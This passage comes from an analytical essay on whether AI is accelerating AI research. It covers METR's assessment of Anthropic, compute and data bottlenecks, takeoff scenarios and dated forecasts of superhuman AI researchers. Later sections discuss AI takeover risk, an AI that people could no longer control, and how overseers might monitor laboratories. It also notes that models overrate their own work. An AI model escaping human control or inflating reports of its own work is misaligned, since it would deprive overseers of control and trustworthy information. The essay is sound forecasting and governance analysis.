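With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates of this kind by close to a factor of ten. The threshold may also be higher than 15%. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than the threefold rate in the calculation. If so, each unit of effort is producing less progress. The calibration can't settle whether premise 4 is true. To find out, a company would need to measure how much more research it gets done for each extra point of capability.

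### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. They judged that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

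METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up is imprecise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, in METR's main calculation, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

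According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. They thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic has said much the same about Claude Mythos Preview, whose scores jumped well above the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's statement that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". A human discovery of this kind gives a one-time gain. The resulting model may speed up later research, but the gain isn't evidence that the feedback loop was already strong.

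Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. It also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic was more definite in public than in private. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's staff agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July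 models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks the finding is more dramatic than it sounds. Her argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) is that to double overall progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than two:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training computing. If the two contribute equally and computing grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
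2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the speed-up is now about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report working about twelve times as fast with the company's internal models. Using twelve instead of four in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation gives a speedup of about 17% per point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, slightly above the 15% threshold. But the internal models probably score higher than Opus 4.8, and if they are 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure falls to 13%. These estimates rely on people's impressions of their own speed,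 so we can conclude only that the true figure may be much closer to the threshold than 9% is.

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Epoch AI found in its office study that models tend to overrate their own output. The increase shows automation spreading quickly, but not how much progress resulted, and the work automated so far may be the easiest.

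METR's finding is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but a feedback loop of any strength would do that. The finding can't show that the loop sustains itself, because staff and computing kept growing throughout, and a weak loop with an *E* of about 0.7 could also double the pace. The best sign of self-sustaining acceleration would be the pace doubling twice without faster growth in staff or computing.

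### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing and organisational investment. In an interview published at the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. He was using the term in its broadest sense, to mean AI helping to build its successors. Both statements could be true if AI is doing more of the work while new ideas are getting harder to find, leaving the overall pace unchanged. One would expect a steady pace from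 a feedback loop that has started but is still weak.

OpenAI's evidence is its record of pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for tracking loss because most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to it, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it.

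The timing suggests a one-time gain. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply its backlog of ideas and use computing power that it couldn't use before. Progress would then look very fast for five or six months without any help from AI. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but thinks that other explanations should have to explain the evidence better. That seems right, but the backlog will be a much less convincing explanation if the loss keeps falling as quickly through 2027.

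Loss also doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3, for example, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. He notes the same weakness but calls loss an excellent research tool.

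The opposite mismatch has appeared at OpenAI. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers noted in December that OpenAI's loss departed from its trend while two capability indices, including the ECI, did not. They hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use long answers. Capability matters more than loss for the feedback loop, because a model that predicts code better speeds up research only if it also does research better.

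### Computing power for experiments

A laboratory with a million AI researchers would still need computing to test their ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and the rest for the final training runs of its products. If labour and computing matter equally, as Cotra assumes, a hundredfold increase in labour with the same chips gives only ten times as much research. If every idea needs its own large test, extra labour adds almost nothing once the chips are fully in use. Economists have tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing in AI research, but the results are inconclusive.

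This brake directly affects whether the condition is met. If a shortage of chips halves the effect of AI capability on discovery in the strong loop, from 1.0 to 0.5, *E* falls from 1.2 to 0.8 and the strong loop becomes the weak one.

One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs. The computing needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, so the same chips can now run far more experiments of that quality. This helps less with improvements that hardly show up in small training runs. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* summarises research on algorithms from 2012 to 2023 that found improvements have larger effects in larger training runs.

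Another reply is that revenue from successful AI pays for more chips. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing ten times a year and OpenAI three or four times, so total growth would have sped up even if neither company had grown faster than before.

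In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the revenue loop can sustain an acceleration even if the loop through algorithms is too weak to do so alone. But the revenue loop depends on power stations, factories and public consent, which AI can't speed up nearly as easily as software. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

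METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. That is good evidence against an immediate shortage of computing power, but because Anthropic expects to keep getting more chips, it doesn't show what would happen if the supply stopped growing.

### Lossy self-improvement

In an Interconnects essay, Lambert says that recursive self-improvement needs a loop that is closed, gets stronger with each round and doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. He expects friction to break down all three conditions in practice and calls the result "lossy self-improvement".

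Much of the loss comes from putting many agents on one problem. Lambert expects 10,000 AI researchers in a data centre to duplicate a great deal of each other's work, because similar models tend to produce similar solutions. Somebody also has to give the agents useful work. A researcher may get a lot out of three or four agents, and a few people can manage thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could think of 300 good tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem.

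He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If a share *p* of a project can be divided among *n* workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, then:

*speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)*

When 90% of the work can be divided, 10,000 agents make the project just under ten times as fast, and a million agents would be hardly any faster. The remaining 10% might be realising that a whole line of experiments is based on a mistake. More copies may not help with that, since agents built on Claude and on GPT made nearly all the same errors of judgment in the CRUX experiments.

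But Amdahl's law assumes that the part of the work that can't be divided takes as long as before, and a better model might shorten it by thinking faster or needing fewer attempts to find the mistake. Cotra imagines the speed-up at Anthropic as a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside, so all their work goes faster, including the parts that can't be divided. If that description is fair, improving agents has a very different effect from adding more of them, and Lambert's argument applies mainly to adding more.

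Lambert also expects research to get harder as AI systems become more complicated. He quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen on a "complexity brake", by which each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen cited patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, this brake lowers the direct effect of existing algorithms on discovery, which is 0.4 in the invented cases. The feedback loop could still be strong if AI capability helps discovery enough.

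When Lambert was a doctoral student, between 2017 and 2022, there was great excitement about AutoML, software that searches automatically for better network designs and settings. It never changed his job. He expects language models to do much more than AutoML did, but not to replace the best researchers soon, because those researchers' main skills are intuition and managing complexity. He also doubts that companies will give AIs billions of dollars of computing to run experiments on their own. Such reluctance would limit full automation more than acceleration, since a few people could approve the largest runs.

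Before METR's assessment, Lambert forecast that progress would look more linear than exponential in hindsight. The doubled pace at Anthropic is evidence against him, though this depends on the scale used to measure progress. A straight line on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in algorithms and computing combined, because each extra 4.5 points takes a doubling of one or the other. Progress could therefore be linear in benchmark points while the underlying efficiency doubled every few months.

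### Does a fixed procedure run out sooner?

Nesov's fixed training procedure needs no new inventions, which makes it easier to automate but probably also easier to exhaust. A company that runs the same procedure on the same kind of data can gain only by using more computing, and each further gain takes twice as much as the last. To keep improving with the same chips, the procedure has to find better data or better tasks.

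Better data counts as efficiency in Cunningham and colleagues' model, because a company with it needs less computing to reach the same level. They think that filtering pretraining data gives a one-time boost, but that training tasks may be easier to keep producing, and that AI could help design them. This is the most hopeful case for the fixed procedure. But in the small-scale experiments where models wrote their own tasks, the tasks tended to become less varied when people stopped supplying new material.

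Other parts of the procedure can improve only up to a fixed limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, no amount of research can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Improving one part also helps less as the other parts come to account for most of the computing. Suppose that AI can improve one of two steps, and that each step uses half of the computing. If AI makes its step ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. If AI makes its step a hundred times as efficient, the whole process becomes 1.98 times as efficient, and further improvements to that step can never take it above two. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the remaining step. They think that AI is likely to help most where results take few resources to check,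 such as in making models cheaper to run, and less with new network designs.

New methods can raise or remove such ceilings. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. People invented the method behind reasoning models, and the InnovationEval results suggest that AI systems can't yet regularly produce comparable methods.

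A loop that is on course to die out could still improve AI enough to keep itself going. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow AI working to raise benchmark scores might happen to find an algorithm that learns from very little data. In the invented weak loop, efficiency doubles five times in less than seven years with no extra staff or chips. At 4.5 points per doubling, that is about 22 points on the ECI, more than the 16 that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Opus 4.8. If an AI that much better could invent learning methods as good as the ones people find, it would contribute more to each new discovery, and *E* could rise above 1 just as the gains from the original procedure were running out.

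## How the order of arrival changes the timing of takeoff

If the feedback loop becomes strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating, how soon takeoff begins, how fast it goes and who notices would depend on what else AI can do at that point. AI companies might automate their own research first, with professional skills following soon afterwards, as Patel expects. Or they might automate it first, but the gains might stay mostly in mathematics, programming and AI research itself, as Reed expects. AI might also learn long professional work before it can take over AI research, or at about the same time.

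### Self-improvement first, with gains that spread

Takeoff is earliest and fastest in this case. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, expect AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Patel thinks AIs as generally capable as people would follow within about a year.

To outsiders the change might look sudden. The forum post *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that every serious AI company is already trying to automate AI research, so easy gains there don't stay unclaimed for long. The companies automate other jobs mainly to raise money. AI research might therefore speed up gradually, while other professions change abruptly once the companies turn to them. (The need for money is a large exception, though. Scores on freelance projects have already risen steeply,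 so some of the easy gains outside AI research are gone too.)

Job statistics would give a late warning because so few people work in AI research. If AI replaced 10,000 researchers in the United States, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.006 percentage points. Patel estimates that information technology makes up about 1% of the economy, and well-specified programming a small fraction of that.

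The delays also add up. Suppose AI companies fully automate their research in January 2028, and by January 2029 their systems match experts in every profession. If employers then take six months to start replacing staff, and statisticians take two more to publish job figures that show a clear change, those figures come out in September 2029. That is twenty months after the acceleration began and eight months after AI matched experts in the last profession. Employers would replace staff in some occupations earlier, but probably not early enough to warn anyone before AI research was automated.

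The early signs would appear inside the companies, where AI would lead a growing share of the research and capabilities would rise faster than staff and computing power could explain. Patel cites one such sign at OpenAI, where the top tenth of AI users among researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Sales may be a poor guide to this progress. In November, Patel and Christiano discussed why revenue growth was slowing even though METR had found that progress had doubled (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

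### Self-improvement first, with gains that stay narrow

Takeoff could start just as early in this case if we measure it by ability at AI research. Training would get much cheaper, and AI would solve more open problems in mathematics. Other professions would change one at a time, as companies found customers and data for each, so world output might not take off for many years.

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that people who worry little about extreme risks often expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years but expect it to transform the real world very slowly. She suggests measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. If AI could do all the intellectual work in those fields from 2028, but each calendar year brought only two years of progress at the old pace, takeoff would be slow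 by this measure even if the AI were brilliant.

The answer might be low partly because physical processes take time. Clark, in *Import AI 455*, expects AI to run into slow parts of the economy, such as drug trials. Even if an AI designs a drug quickly, a trial may still need to follow patients for two years.

If AI could improve itself before it could do long professional work, benchmark scores and mathematical results would suggest a takeoff while most employers saw only modest changes. Narrow abilities could still be dangerous. Christiano argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

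### How much would real-world experience slow takeoff down?

If Reed is right, the speed of takeoff depends on how much of the remaining progress needs experience in the real economy. Suppose that AI needs ten more years of progress at the 2025 pace to match experts in every profession, and that automated research runs ten times faster than research did in 2025. A share *d* of the progress depends on real-world experience, which AI still gains at the old pace. If one part has to finish before the other starts, then:

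*time in years = 10 × (1 − d)/10 + 10 × d = (1 − d) + 10d*

| Share that needs real-world experience (*d*) | Time for research | Time for experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year | 0 | 1 year |
| 0.2 | 0.8 years | 2 years | 2.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 years | 5 years | 5.5 years |

When a fifth of the progress needs real-world experience, gaining that experience already takes most of the time. Making research a hundred times faster instead of ten would only shorten the total from 2.8 years to about 2.1, while doubling the pace at which AI gains experience would shorten it to 1.8. A company in this position would do better to find more customers than to speed up its research further.

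The illustration leaves out a good deal. The two parts would probably overlap, since a company can collect experience while its research continues. With complete overlap, the total is 2 years at *d* = 0.2 and 5 years at *d* = 0.5. The pace of research would also change, speeding up if the feedback loop is strong and slowing down if it is weak.

*d* would fall as AI became more sample-efficient, and many copies working at once would gain experience faster than before. The share also differs between jobs. It may be close to zero for preparing tax returns and high for hiring managers. If so, AI would master bookkeeping years before personnel work, and takeoff would have no single date.

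Bottlenecks other than real-world experience could also slow progress. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models AI's effect on a field of research using the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. A shortage of chips for experiments would act like a larger *d*, even if AI needed no outside experience.

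### Professional work first, or at the same time

If replacing the best AI researchers takes the same abilities as other long professional work, takeoff has to wait until AI can do the hardest parts of that work. That could take a long time. The AI researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation, for example, is 2040. But takeoff could start sooner. If training for one occupation after another goes well, AI could do most office work before 2030, while AI research still needs people to choose its direction.

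The public signs would include less hiring for some kinds of work, higher output per worker, and growing revenue for AI companies as businesses bought more of their services. All this could happen well before any laboratory could run without researchers. Narayanan expects a gradual change of this kind, and argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no company's laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

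If AI automated long professional work before AI research, growth would probably be slower at first, because employers adopt new technology at different speeds. But if AI research were automated later, businesses would already know how to use AI and would already be supplying money and data for that research. World output might then rise faster than if AI research had been automated on its own.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, published by Open Philanthropy, measures takeoff across the whole economy. Takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate 100%. Davidson's best guess was that going from 20% to 100% would require 10,000 times as much "effective compute", which combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. That would take four years if effective compute grew tenfold a year,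 or two years if it grew a hundredfold a year. These percentages describe what AI is capable of doing, and companies would still have to adapt it to particular jobs, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains.

Astral Codex Ten also points out that the words "slow" and "fast" are confusing, because a "slow" takeoff brings powerful AI sooner. If a gradual path and a sudden one reach human level on the same date, AI on the gradual path is more capable at every earlier date, which gives people more time to see human-level AI coming.

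Davidson's model originally put full economic automation at around 2040. According to *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, newer data moved this to 2030, partly because the inputs to AI had grown five times faster than the model assumed. The model's starting point also suits 2026 less well than it suited 2023. It measures takeoff from when AI can do 20% of all cognitive work, which could miss the beginning of a takeoff that happens inside a few AI companies.

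### The AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues forecast two milestones, and the gap between them is roughly how long self-improvement takes to produce professional competence. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists once a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

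The group's forecasts had changed more slowly until then. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates only slightly but added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. The forecasters had become dissatisfied with relying on time horizons, because it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

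Lifland and colleagues then changed their minds after METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI has progressed at 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even their model's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of them think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

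Their methods give a range of dates for SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that people at AI companies report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising benefit to research of each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
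| Keep only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The simulations involved running the full model under many different assumptions and discarding every run that didn't show the observed speed-up in November 2026. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May gives later dates, because it implies that AI's effect has been growing more slowly than in most of the other runs.

The methods agree partly because they share the same evidence. Most depend on METR's assessment or on what Anthropic and its staff report, so most of the dates would shift together if a one-time gain explained much of Anthropic's pace. METR would not be surprised if the true figure for the change in pace were anywhere between 1.3 and 3. Several of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation, and including it would bring the dates forward. Lifland and colleagues published in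 a hurry and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that these would overturn the main conclusions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks people who revised their forecasts sharply after METR's assessment should have done so months earlier, and that some are now overreacting. That seems fair, given that one report about one company moved a forecast by more than a year.

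### What if judgment about real value improves more slowly?

*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), published eight days after the AI Futures update, presents a model derived from that update. The model treats research taste as two skills: judging which small-scale gains will transfer to full-size training, and judging which better scores are valid, meaning that they reflect real value.

AI gets quick feedback on transfer, but feedback on validity often requires trying the model on real work. ronbodkin therefore expects AI's judgment about validity to improve much more slowly.

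In the AI Futures model, research taste rises by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. That would take an AI from the level of a median researcher to roughly that of the best in 700. ronbodkin keeps this rate for transfer but uses 0.5 standard deviations for validity, which would take a median AI only to about the 69th percentile. When both skills improve at the faster rate, ronbodkin's model predicts TED-AI in June 2027, close to the AI Futures median of July 2027. With the slower rate for validity, it predicts February 2029.

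One of the skills improves six times more slowly, but the forecast moves by only 20 months because progress speeds up. At the 2025 pace of 0.5 standard deviations per year, a gain of 3 standard deviations would take six years. If research runs at three times that pace on average, the same gain takes two years.

Reed would probably reject the model's assumption that faster research also brings faster improvement in judgment about real value. If that judgment depends on customers and on decisions that take time to play out, it may improve with calendar time instead. A gain of 3 standard deviations would then take until late 2032, however fast the laboratories worked. The difference between 2029 and 2032 depends on whether experience arrives faster when research does, which is the same assumption as *d* in the illustration.

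The figure of 0.5 is also an unmeasured assumption. The model accounts for the time researchers spend implementing ideas, judging experiments and overseeing agents, but it assumes that computing power grows by about 180% a year regardless of what AI achieves. ronbodkin considers that reasonable for about two years, unless the market crashes. The model is most useful for showing that moderate doubt about validity can delay takeoff without preventing it.

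### Which forecasts disagree about the same thing?

A forecast means little unless it specifies a milestone. Mowshowitz lists six things people may mean by AI "timelines", including the development of a particular ability, an effect on the physical world, the point when people are functionally out of the AI research loop, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. If self-improvement comes first and its gains spread, these might all happen within a year or two of each other. If the gains stay narrow, they could be decades apart.

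The main dated forecasts of 2026 refer to quite different events:

| Forecaster and month | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov, March | AGI or recursive self-improvement | Median of 2032–2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), assuming it happens this century |
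| Clark, May | A frontier model trains its own successor without human help | About 30% for 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Patel, November | AI as good as the best people at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| Patel, November | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Christiano, November | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government | About 1 in 3 within a year if nobody slows down |
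| Lifland and colleagues, November | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The panel's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting world events.

Nesov gives the most detail about why his probability is spread over many years. He is one of the main sources of the argument that automated routine research could be enough, and in his comments under *Sparks of RSI?* he calls it the most likely cause if AGI arrives as early as 2026 or 2027. But he puts most of his probability on unknown breakthroughs and unexpected effects of scale. He expects each AI company's computing power to grow two- to fourfold a year until about 2029, and the easy discoveries this allows to last until about 2032. He therefore gives each year from 2027 to 2032 about a 10% chance, and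 later years less.

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that people who expect powerful AI within a few years can double or triple their median forecast just by changing the definition. She defines automation by what would happen to a sector's progress or output if all the people, or all the machines, disappeared:

- **Adequacy:** the machines can make at least some progress alone. Farming has never reached this point. Tractors multiply the harvest, but without people they would stand still.
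- **Parity:** losing the AIs would do more damage than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise if the people left. Chess is already like this, since a human partner only adds cost.

Cotra applies these to AI research and to AI production, which includes the chips, factories and power stations, making six milestones. If losing its people would slow a laboratory's progress by 60% and losing its AIs would slow it by 80%, the laboratory has passed parity in AI research. It still has not reached "full automation" as Cotra defined it earlier in the year, which requires that losing the technical staff slow progress by less than 25%.

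In April, Cotra thought that AI systems left alone would get stuck and that research would stop within weeks, although she wouldn't have been totally shocked if AI had already reached adequacy. She expected adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years later. So even in one person's forecast for one sector, "AI can do AI research" could refer to dates about two years apart.

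The definition of SAR is close to parity, because it compares a company without people to a company without AIs. Clark's milestone looks more like adequacy, since the AI has to build a successor alone but not as quickly as a good human team would. Clark's milestone should therefore be easier and come first. Yet Clark gave it about a 30% chance for 2027, while Lifland and colleagues think SAR is more likely than not to arrive that year. They seem to disagree about more than definitions, although Clark wrote six months before METR's assessment and might give a higher figure now.

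Definitions can't explain the gap between Patel and the panel either. Patel's milestone is harder, because its standard is the best expert in a field rather than a 90th-percentile professional, but he expects it about twenty years sooner. The panel's forecasting record may be a reason to doubt its dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. But a poor record over 18 months is weaker evidence about two-decade forecasts than about short ones, particularly for jobs whose results take a long time to appear.

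In other cases, definitions explain most of the difference. In their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Full automation also requires employers to use the machines, but 69 years is a long time for adoption to take. Sarma and colleagues also note that different wordings of the same question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

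Erdil and Kokotajlo both estimated the probability that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. They agreed that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan.

### What should overseers watch?

If Patel or Lifland and colleagues are right, the most important information is about how AI companies use their own systems, and much of it may never become public. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to withhold models that could do AI research, and only a fifth expected companies to release them. The most common reason given for withholding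 them was that a released model would also help competitors. Ten people mentioned that chips serving customers can't be used for research. Others expected the need for revenue to force companies to release their models, as it has so far.

Sarma and colleagues regard how much AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant early indicator of rapid gains. They suggest revising longer forecasts if, for example, AI systems complete multiweek software projects alone or substantially automate more than half of AI research. AI has arguably already met the first condition for software that a program can easily check. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, which is about halfway to the second condition if leading work counts as automating it.

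Reports would have to come often. At ten times the 2025 pace, an annual report would cover ten years of progress, and even a quarterly one would cover two and a half. Christiano doubts that the companies' governance is mature enough for them to notice problems early and respond properly. He puts the risk of an AI takeover within the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement.

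Narayanan also focuses on the research loop, though he doesn't think an intelligence explosion is close. He expects people to remain the bottleneck and thinks this is good, because it gives them regular opportunities to step in. A fully closed loop would remove those opportunities, so he considers it a better target for regulation than thresholds of computing power. Someone can therefore support a rule that people must stay in the research loop without expecting a fast takeoff.

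If Reed is right, overseers should pay more attention to deployment and access to data. They would want to know which AI companies can train on the records of hospitals, banks and law firms, whether the agreements granting that access exclude rivals, and how often customers reject the AI's work. A company that handled half of a country's legal work might build a lead that rivals could not overcome with a better algorithm. Competition and data-protection authorities probably have more of the necessary powers than the institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities.

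Employment figures are most useful if AI masters long professional work before recursive self-improvement, or at the same time. Sarma and colleagues say that governments can adjust workforce policy in response to observed job losses, while safety measures should respond to what AI can do. This approach works if jobs disappear over a decade. If AI catches up with every profession within a year of automating its own research, even workforce policy would come too late if it waited for observed job losses.

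Monitoring the laboratories is more urgent than monitoring jobs and deployment, even for someone who thinks Reed's view is more likely than Patel's. If Patel is right and overseers watch only jobs and deployment, they may find out about takeoff after it has happened. Close monitoring of the laboratories would, if Reed is right, only waste some money and irritate a few companies.

It also needs the companies' cooperation, and each has reason to withhold information if its rivals publish less. Some milestones would be hard to notice even from inside a company. Cotra points out that nobody would hand all of a laboratory's research to AIs that could only just manage it, so AIs could reach adequacy without anyone noticing. Overseers could instead ask for a small trial in which AI agents run one research programme alone for a month while a comparable team carries on as usual.
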